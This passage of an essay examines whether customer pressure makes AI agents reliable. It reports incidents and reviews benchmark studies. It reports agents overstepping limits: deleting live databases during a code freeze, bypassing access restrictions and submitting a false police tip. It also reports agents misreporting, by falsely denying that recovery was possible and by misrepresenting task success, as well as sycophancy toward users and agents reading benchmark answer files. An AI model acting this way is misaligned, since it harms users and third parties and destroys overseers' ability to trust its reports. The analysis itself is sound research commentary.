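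Usage figures have the same weakness, because many people who use the Claude app never use Claude Code. Nolan cites an estimate from the web traffic firm Similarweb that the app had 20 million monthly users by the end of February, and that growth more than doubled in March, when the first change was already in force.

Anthropic was also short of computing power. It told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, and in a test on about 2% of new sign-ups, its pricing page left Claude Code out of the $20 plan. A vendor that can't serve everyone who wants to buy loses little when a customer cancels, because it can sell the freed capacity to someone else. Similarly, a clerk who can get a similar job next month loses little by being fired. A lasting reputation for poor quality could still hurt the vendor once it had capacity to spare.

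Even with account records, a researcher would struggle to isolate the effect of the decline. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on the day of the postmortem. Anthropic had also reportedly moved its business customers to usage-based pricing, which one analyst thought could triple heavy users' bills.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of a community for software companies, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. Fortune reported, mainly from Lemkin's posts, that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had frozen the project, which was supposed to prevent any changes. The agent then falsely told him that restoring the data would not work, but he recovered it manually.

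Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable". He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve its recovery tools and add a planning-only mode for the agent. These changes limit the damage the agent can do if it violates a freeze, but they don't make the underlying model less likely to violate one. An application vendor can make them without waiting for a model provider. Lemkin called them "good, important steps" but thought tools like Replit's were not yet ready for many commercial uses.

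This is one of the better cases for the firing argument, because a customer complained and the vendor changed its product. But Lemkin had an audience of potential Replit customers. A retailer with the same complaint and no following might have received only a reply from customer support, without any change to the product.

PocketOS, the car rental software company, lost its database nine months later in an accident involving more companies. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* relies on a post by PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, and includes no reply from Cursor, Anthropic or Railway. According to the article, the agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing, when it deleted the live data. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* also records a 30-hour outage,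 but software wrote the entry, which includes no independent investigation.

Crane blamed Railway more than Cursor. Besides not asking for confirmation, Railway kept the backups on the same storage volume as the data, which is why one command destroyed both. It had also encouraged customers to use coding agents. Many commenters blamed PocketOS for trusting an agent with critical work. Each of the four companies could have prevented the loss or reduced it:

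| Company | What it could have done |
|---|---|
| Railway | Asked for confirmation, or stored backups separately |
| Cursor | Blocked destructive commands that the user had not requested |
| Anthropic | Trained the model to check what a command would affect before running it |
| PocketOS | Kept powerful access tokens out of the agent's reach, and a recent backup elsewhere |

Crane asked the agent to explain itself, and it replied that it had "guessed instead of verifying" and broken its rules. The rule it quoted banned destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code. A careful employee would have understood that this also ruled out deleting a storage volume, but the rule did not literally cover that command. A vendor that had put down a deposit against breaches of the rule might therefore have owed nothing.

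PocketOS worked from a three-month-old backup until Railway recovered the data two days later. Meanwhile, Crane spent a day helping the rental companies reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. These companies were PocketOS's customers, so PocketOS was the only vendor they could punish by leaving.

Computing reports no change to any of the vendors' products. Crane called for stricter confirmations, access tokens with narrower permissions, proper backups, simpler recovery and better guardrails for agents. The first four would also protect a company from a tired employee's mistakes, and none of them requires a more reliable model.

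### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter people and agree with them too readily. Researchers call this sycophancy. It could be dangerous as well as irritating. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that when someone posing as a person with an eating disorder asked for affirmations, ChatGPT wrote some that celebrated hunger.

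OpenAI trains a model partly by scoring its answers and making high-scoring ones more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to the model added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery. In an invented example, a candid answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If quality counts for 80% of the total, the candid answer scores higher overall, 0.82 to 0.74. If quality counts for only 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.78 to 0.74, and training favours flattery even though nobody asked for it.

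Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the users' approval, and later called this the wrong decision.

The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the model was not behaving as it should, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. OpenAI responded much faster than Anthropic did a year later, probably because anyone could recognise the flattery and a single update had caused it.

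Many of these users preferred the faulty answers, at least at first, whereas the firing argument assumes that customers dislike errors. A vendor trying only to keep its users happy would have released the update, as OpenAI did. People may enjoy flattery in a single answer and tire of it over a week. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Longer trials would not necessarily reveal the problem, though, because some of the people flattery harms most may never complain.

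OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to let problems such as hallucination, deception and unreliability block a release even when user ratings were good, and to announce even subtle updates. Willison (2025) called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin" but welcomed the fuller one that followed.

If OpenAI lost users over the update, the loss did not last. OpenAI counted 500 million weekly users at the time, and Nolan reports 900 million a year later. ChatGPT improved in many ways over that year, so the growth does not show that users forgave the update, or that most of them noticed it.

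### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, by having it invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in and submitted the tip form. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes part of the message: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area."

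CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic told the police about the false tip on 7 October, 81 days later. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police had not known about it. They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached an investigator. If the tip had looked more convincing, detectives might have spent time on it, and the victim's family might have heard about a witness who did not exist.

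Two days after telling the police, Anthropic described several kinds of unintended action by Claude in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In some cases, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. In others, it got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token, or used link-shortening services to evade limits on what it could fetch. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

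Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did something similar when it ran into a credential mismatch. A deployer may value persistence in an agent that has to finish a job, but when the obstacle protects someone else's website, the website's owner bears the risk.

Neither the police nor the victim's family had hired Claude, so they could complain but had no subscription to cancel. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that police officials met Anthropic's representatives. Anthropic also briefed the White House, notified every agency involved and said it was changing its training. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal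 evaluations. It gave up this useful way of testing its models even though no customer had threatened to leave over the tip. It may have acted out of concern for safety, its reputation or possible government action, and the public facts are consistent with all three.

### The cases compared

| Case | Who noticed | How long it took | Who bore the loss | What the vendor changed | Custom afterwards |
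|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Users and OpenAI | About 4 days to withdraw it | Users | Restored the old version, added tests | 500 million weekly users, 900 million a year later |
| Replit, July 2025 | The customer | Not reported | The customer | Separated databases, improved recovery | Not reported |
| Claude Code, March to April 2026 | Users | 47 days to fix everything | Subscribers | Reversed or fixed the changes, promised tests | Some cancellations, no count |
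| PocketOS, April 2026 | The customer | 2 days to recover the data | PocketOS and rental companies | None reported | Not reported |
| Police tip, July 2026 | Anthropic | 81 days to tell the police | The police | Cut web access in tests, changed training | No customer involved |

In most of these cases, the vendor corrected something after people complained. No vendor is known to have lost enough customers to affect its revenue. Customers' threat to leave may still have had an effect, because a threat that works does not have to be carried out. OpenAI withdrew its update within days, which it could have done because it expected to lose users otherwise or because its managers were embarrassed.

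The corrections also seem to have stayed largely within the companies that made them. Replit separated test data from live data in 2025, yet in 2026 a different agent on a different host could still delete a live database from a test environment. OpenAI published its lesson about subtle updates and narrow tests ten months before Anthropic made the first of its changes to Claude Code. These two repetitions don't show that the warnings were useless, because other vendors may have learned from both accounts and avoided similar failures, which would leave no public record.

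### Failures that nobody publicises

All five cases became public because someone with an audience complained or the vendor chose to disclose them. Most errors are not publicised in either way. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study of 8,600 real sessions for Transluce, a research organisation that also offers software for analysing agents, found that the agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of sessions, or roughly 170. In one, the agent said it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one that it could not convert. A user who believes such a message has no reason to complain or change vendor.

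A list of famous failures also leaves out how many tasks agents performed. If publicised failures doubled in a year while the number of tasks tripled, the rate per task would fall by a third, but the news would make it seem that agents were getting worse. Reports could also fall without any improvement in agents if journalists lost interest in deleted databases.

Much of what outsiders know about the causes of these failures comes from the vendors themselves. Only Anthropic can see why it lowered Claude Code's reasoning effort, and it withheld the names of the organisations in its October report, partly at their request. If California is right, OpenAI kept about two thirds of its incidents out of its public reports.

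Judging vendors by their published failures would therefore be a mistake, as judging Edmondson's nursing units by their recorded errors would have been. A vendor that investigates complaints and publishes a detailed postmortem gives customers more reasons to leave than one that quietly fixes the fault. If customers leave the first vendor and stay with the second, both have a reason to publish less.

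## Tests of whether models have become more reliable

Unlike published failures, benchmarks can show how often agents err, because researchers set the tasks and check every result. Researchers can also run old and new models on the same benchmark to see how models have changed while vendors have been competing for customers. But most benchmarks report only accuracy, and a deployer needs to know more than that.

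### Why accuracy is not reliability

Suppose an erratic agent has an independent 90% chance of success each time it attempts a task. Its chance of succeeding in all of five runs is 0.9⁵, or 59%. A steady agent that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth is also 90% accurate, but it succeeds in all five runs on 90% of the tasks. The retailer could find out which requests the steady agent gets wrong, such as those with gift receipts, and send them to a clerk. The erratic agent could fail on any request, and it might approve one shopper's refund and refuse another's identical claim.

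*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates variation between runs of the same task from variation between tasks, and real agents show both. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran each of seven recent models five times on each of 100 programming tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit in 26.6% of its runs. The table compares its results with those of two hypothetical agents with the same success rate, one purely erratic and one purely steady.

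| | Tasks with full credit at least once | Tasks with full credit all five times |
|---|---|---|
| Purely erratic agent | 79 | 0 |
| Purely steady agent | 27 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47 | 9 |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra earned full credit in slightly fewer runs (23.4%) but was more consistent, succeeding at least once on 36 tasks and all five times on 15. Vrdoljak and colleagues suggest Opus 5.5 for someone who can collect several attempts and check them, and GPT-6 Astra for someone who needs a single attempt to be right. The second case includes refund agents, which get only one attempt.

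These figures understate how well the models would do on everyday work, because the benchmark includes only tasks that are hard for current models, and full credit is a strict standard. With partial credit, Opus 5.5 scored 67%. However, the researchers discarded and repeated any run that reached the limit on steps or length, including 27 by Opus 5.5, whereas a customer would have to count such a run as a failure.

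### Princeton's tests of 15 models

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, including refunds and cancellations. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26.

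They measured four aspects of reliability:

- Consistency: they ran every task five times, with the randomness setting at zero where the vendor allowed it, and compared the results, the actions taken and the cost.
- Robustness: they made the agent's software tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed details such as date formats, and reworded each instruction in five ways.
- Predictability: they asked the agent after each task how confident it was that it had succeeded.
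- Safety: they had GPT-4o read the records and look for broken rules, such as refunding more than the customer had paid.

The formula for the consistency of results is

*C* = average over all tasks of (2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. Five successes in five runs give a score of 1, four give 0.36, and three give 0.04. In the earlier example, the steady agent scores 1 and the erratic agent scores about 0.71 on average, although both have 90% accuracy. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, because the formula measures only whether the agent repeats itself.

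The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

Calibration and rule-following improved most. Older models often gave high confidence estimates for tasks they had failed. Recent ones, especially Claude models, gave more realistic estimates, but most models remained badly overconfident on τ-bench. Recent models also broke fewer rules, and most of their violations were of low or moderate severity. For every model, the most common violation on τ-bench was getting a charge or refund wrong, which is the error the retailer worries about.

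The models made much less progress in identifying which tasks they would fail. An agent that gets 80% of its tasks right and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a supervisor decide which refunds to check. On τ-bench, recent models did somewhat better than older ones, but most models' confidence was still almost useless for picking out errors. On GAIA, recent models showed no clear improvement, and some of the newest did worse than older ones.

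Consistency also improved little. Models that could solve a task often failed it on another run. They tended to take similar actions each time, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task. Most models handled tool failures well, but several did noticeably worse on GAIA when the researchers reworded the instructions.

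The three providers' overall scores were close, and Rabanser and colleagues conclude that the whole industry has reached a plateau. This fits Hirschman's description of equally flawed vendors that exchange unhappy customers. But close scores don't show that competition is weak, because strong competition can also make products similar.

### Whether the improvements were small

Rabanser and colleagues describe the gains in reliability as small. Readers can check this against the scores in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where overall reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87.

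| | Least reliable agent | Most reliable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 17% | 75% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Tasks in which the agent broke a rule | 33% | 2% |

The most reliable agent fails about 70% less often than the least reliable one, and its reliability score is about 58% closer to a perfect 1. By these measures, reliability lags behind accuracy, but not by much.

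However, about three quarters of the difference in overall reliability comes from predictability, and an agent can score higher on predictability just by becoming more accurate. Predictability is 1 minus the average squared gap between the agent's confidence and the result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. An agent that always reports 100% confidence therefore has a predictability score equal to its accuracy. If its accuracy rose from 17% to 80%, its predictability would rise from 0.17 to 0.80, although its confidence would still not distinguish its successes from its failures.

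The tracker's three most accurate agents succeed on 79% or 80% of tasks and score 0.80 or 0.81 for predictability. Each would have scored 0.83 or 0.84 if it had always reported its average success rate as its confidence. When one of its successes was paired with one of its failures, the most accurate agent had reported higher confidence in the success only 54% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected by chance.

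"Small" therefore fairly describes the progress in consistency and in foreseeing failure. Robustness had little room to improve, at least against the problems the researchers introduced. But "small" understates the progress on rule-breaking, because any deployer would notice the difference between 33 violations in 100 tasks and 2 in 100. These comparisons are between the least and most reliable agents, not necessarily the oldest and newest, so they cannot show how fast models improved.

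In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss why they might be wrong. One possibility is that unpredictable errors won't matter once they are rare enough. They think high-stakes autonomous work would require 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and doubt that agents are on course to reach it. At 99.9%, the refund agent would make one error a week instead of 20, and at 99.999% it would make about one every two years. They also acknowledge that reliability isn't necessarily improving slowly just because it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If the trend they had then measured continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable in three years. They don't expect this, because they think each tenfold reduction in unreliability will be about as hard as the last.

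The study is also limited because it covers only two benchmarks, connects the models to their tools in only one way on each, and relies on a language model to judge safety. The researchers' choice of measures was partly subjective, though they made it before running the experiments. Setting randomness to zero may also make agents look more consistent than they are in normal use.

Even specialists found reliability difficult to measure. The first version of the consistency formula gave a task zero unless all five runs agreed, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five scored no better than one that succeeded three times. Several readers pointed out the mistake. The researchers also found that agents could open a file containing GAIA's answers, and in many cases an agent went straight to a website that hosted them. A retailer testing two vendors' agents could easily make similar mistakes.

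### Results for newer models

In the Princeton tracker's latest results, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. On τ-bench, the newest models improved slightly. Evidence on later models is more scattered. *ChiProgramBench* (2026) had models reconstruct electronic circuits from experiments on their pins, with two attempts at each of 18 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 passed both attempts on 33% of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra did so on 28%, or 39% with guidance about what the circuit was for. These results show that the newest models are still inconsistent on hard problems, but not whether they are more consistent than older models.

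*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) offers some of the best evidence that greater capability makes models more reliable. It compared two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, on finding the causes of faults in computer systems, with three attempts at each case. Sol's advantage was mostly in consistency. The share of cases it solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher than Luna's, but the share it solved in some attempts and not others was 7% to 8%, compared with 32% to 36% for Luna.

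This conflicts with Princeton's finding that smaller models are often just as consistent. The kind of task may explain the difference, since an agent can go wrong in more ways on GAIA than in a diagnosis. *The "I Don't Know" Filter* (2026) reports results that fall in between. In earlier research on agents that call software functions, some models' success rate had dropped by almost half by the fourth repetition. The newer models in the 2026 study declined less, but repeated calls still lowered their scores.

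### Scoring that rewards guessing

One reason models rarely warn of their own failures may be that benchmarks don't reward them for it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Suppose two models know the answers to the same 60 questions out of 100. The cautious model says it doesn't know the other 40, while the bold one guesses and gets 10 right. The bold model scores 70 points to the cautious model's 60, even though it gave 30 wrong answers and the cautious model gave none.

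Now suppose that a wrong answer costs 3 points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, the expected score from answering is

*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than 75%. Answering gains 0.6 points on average at 90% confidence and loses 0.6 at 60%. The cautious model in the example still scores 60, but the bold one now gets 70 − 90, or −20. The threshold comes from the same formula that showed when a refund agent should ask a person for help, with one point in place of the $1 fee.

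Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, could give some credit, but might still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained invented facts. Because developers use benchmark scores to choose between training methods, the scoring affects the models that customers get. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, so the criticism comes partly from inside a vendor.

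They propose stating the penalty in the question, so a model can decide whether to risk an answer. A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in April 2026, tests how scoring affects the appeal of a simple safeguard. Under this safeguard, a model answers a question twice and withholds its answer if the two responses disagree. The researchers tried this on 4,326 factual questions. The table shows the percentage of questions each model got right and wrong, calculated from the published scores.

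| Model | Right, without safeguard | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, without safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

The safeguard cut GPT-5's wrong answers by about two thirds, but it would have lowered the model's score on an ordinary leaderboard by seven points. Once the questions included the scoring rules, the safeguard improved the scores of all four models. Without it, all four scored below zero when a wrong answer lost 3 points, even though the question included this penalty, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

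Benchmark scoring shows little sign of change. According to the *Nature* article, the vast majority of popular benchmarks still graded answers as right or wrong. ExpertCrowd-SWE, from November 2026, gives partial credit and penalises changes that a careful engineer would reject. But an agent that leaves the code untouched gets zero, so reporting that it can't do the job scores no better than breaking the software.

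Some vendors have made their models more reliable. According to Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI's o4-mini gets slightly more answers right than its GPT-5-mini on the same set of factual questions, but more than three quarters of o4-mini's answers are wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer. It therefore looks slightly worse on accuracy, the usual measure, but is much safer to rely on. They also report that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models.

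GPT-5.5 is a less encouraging example. The website Live in the Future reports that it got 57% of the answers right on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, which was a record at the time. But on nearly nine in ten of the questions it did not get right, it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. OpenAI had promised a year earlier to let hallucination block a release, and its research summary *Why language models hallucinate* points out that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining. The result does not prove that OpenAI broke its promise, since the questions may be much harder than what customers usually ask, but it suggests that a vendor can understand the problem and still sell a model that guesses when it should abstain.

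### How models respond to pushy users

Vendors differ more in how their models behave under pressure than in Princeton's overall scores. In *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) tested 60 models from 13 vendors in scenes where a user pushes for something over four messages. In one, the user insists that 5 × 9 is 54. In others, the user asks for a doctor's note for a fake sick day, or for encouragement to quit a job and trade shares. Parikh decided in advance what position the model should keep in each scene, and counted it as folding if it ever gave that position up. A refund agent faces the same kind of pressure when a shopper begs for a refund that the policy forbids.

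Newer and more capable models gave in less. How they responded depended heavily on the vendor. Parikh identified 17 ways of holding firm or giving in, and for six of them the vendor accounted for 43% to 59% of the variation between models. Chance alone would produce about 16% on average. Anthropic's models tended to acknowledge the user's feelings, warn of the consequences and offer an alternative. OpenAI's did less of all three. Google's more often cited their own rules or the fact that they were AI. Four of the six differences reappeared in a second set of scenes. Language models did most of the labelling, but the differences remained when Parikh excluded each vendor's own models from the labelling.

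It is less clear that the vendor affects whether a model folds. In the original three scenes, the difference between vendors could have been due to chance. In the six later scenes, Anthropic's models folded 7% of the time, xAI's 12%, OpenAI's 38%, Google's 44% and Meta's 58%. Much of that gap comes from one scene, in which a nursing student wants to drop out in the last semester to run an online shop. Many models warned the student twice and then apologised for being negative, which Parikh counted as folding but admits many people would find reasonable. All nine OpenAI models from 2026 did this both times, and seven of them did not fold in any other scene. Without that scene, the difference between vendors was smaller but still unlikely to be due to chance alone.

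Parikh's study and Princeton's tests measured different things, so Parikh's results don't contradict the similar scores in Princeton's tests. Together, they suggest that vendors can give their models distinctive habits. If models from all three large providers remain inconsistent, either consistency is much harder to train than good manners or vendors have put less effort into it.

### What a customer gains by switching

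A retailer that leaves a vendor because its agent misreads gift receipts gains nothing if the next vendor's agent misreads them too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared as many as 349 models and found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. Two of Meta's models did so 97% of the time, which is unsurprising because they share a common base. But a Google model and one from Writer, another AI company, did so more than 99% of the time, and neither company has announced any connection between them. If two models erred independently on a question with four options, they would choose the same wrong answer a third of the time.

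More accurate models made fewer errors, but their errors were more alike. The study covered test answers and résumé ratings from models that vendors have since replaced, so it gives no direct estimate for refund agents.

Shared errors also make a second vendor less useful as a check on the first. Suppose two agents each get 2% of refunds wrong, or 20 a week, and the retailer has a clerk review every request on which they disagree. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on the same request only 0.4 times a week. If they shared half their errors, ten wrong decisions a week would go unreviewed.

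Switching can help more than this suggests if the customer uses an open-weight model, because quality also depends on the company that hosts it. *You Cannot Pick a Provider from the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared hosts of six such models. On mathematics problems, the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B ranged from 40% to 75% across 11 hosts. The samples for those two figures were small, but larger tests also found serious problems. One host's version of the same model performed almost normally on knowledge questions but failed badly at multi-step reasoning.

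Customers could not reliably avoid bad hosts by paying more. In all 21 of the larger comparisons, more expensive hosts tended to be faster, but price had almost no relation to accuracy. The most expensive host scored more than five percentage points below the best host in 17% of cases, compared with 28% for the cheapest. A high price mostly bought speed, which customers can see immediately, rather than guaranteeing quality as it can in Klein and Leffler's model.

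Hosts' quality also changed without notice. When He and colleagues repeated their tests 13 and 43 days later, prices had hardly changed, but some hosts had become less accurate or less available. A benchmark run on a single date would not detect such changes, and could also have missed the temporary decline in Claude Code. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating reliability tests regularly for this reason.

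### Why models improved

None of these studies can show how much of the improvement is due to pressure from customers. Models may have become more reliable because vendors feared losing business, because more capable models make fewer mistakes of every kind, or because vendors cared about safety for their own reasons. To separate these causes, researchers would need comparable models from developers with no customers to lose, and no test includes such models.

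The pattern of progress offers some hints about whether customers drove it. If they did, models should have improved most at what customers notice. The fall in rule-breaking fits this, and so does the slow progress in consistency, because a customer who submits each request only once never sees what the agent would have done on another run. But wrong charges and refunds remain the most common violation, even though they are easier to notice than most errors and cost deployers money directly.

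Rabanser and colleagues think vendors may have deliberately trained their models to be better calibrated and to break fewer rules. They cannot confirm this, because vendors keep their training methods secret. Even if they could, they still would not know why the vendors did it. A vendor might train a model to refuse forbidden refunds because it wants to keep its customers, or because its researchers are worried about more dangerous kinds of disobedience.

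The effect of capability is just as hard to isolate. In Parikh's study, more capable models gave in less, but capability rose so closely with release date that the study could not determine which mattered. Competition for customers also changed over the same years, so a simple trend cannot separate its effect from that of capability or release date.

A change in scoring would be a better test. If a popular leaderboard started subtracting points for wrong answers in some subjects but not others, researchers could see whether new models answered "I don't know" more often in the subjects with the penalty. This would show whether vendors respond to the scores customers look at, though not whether they respond to losing customers.

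Researchers could also compare companies that host the same open-weight model, because differences in the model's capability or its developer's priorities cannot explain why one host performs worse than another. They could combine repeated accuracy tests like those of He and colleagues with records of each host's customers to check whether customers leave after accuracy falls and whether hosts that lose more customers fix the problem sooner. The results would apply most directly to hosts, which can restore an existing model's quality much more easily than a model provider can train a better model.
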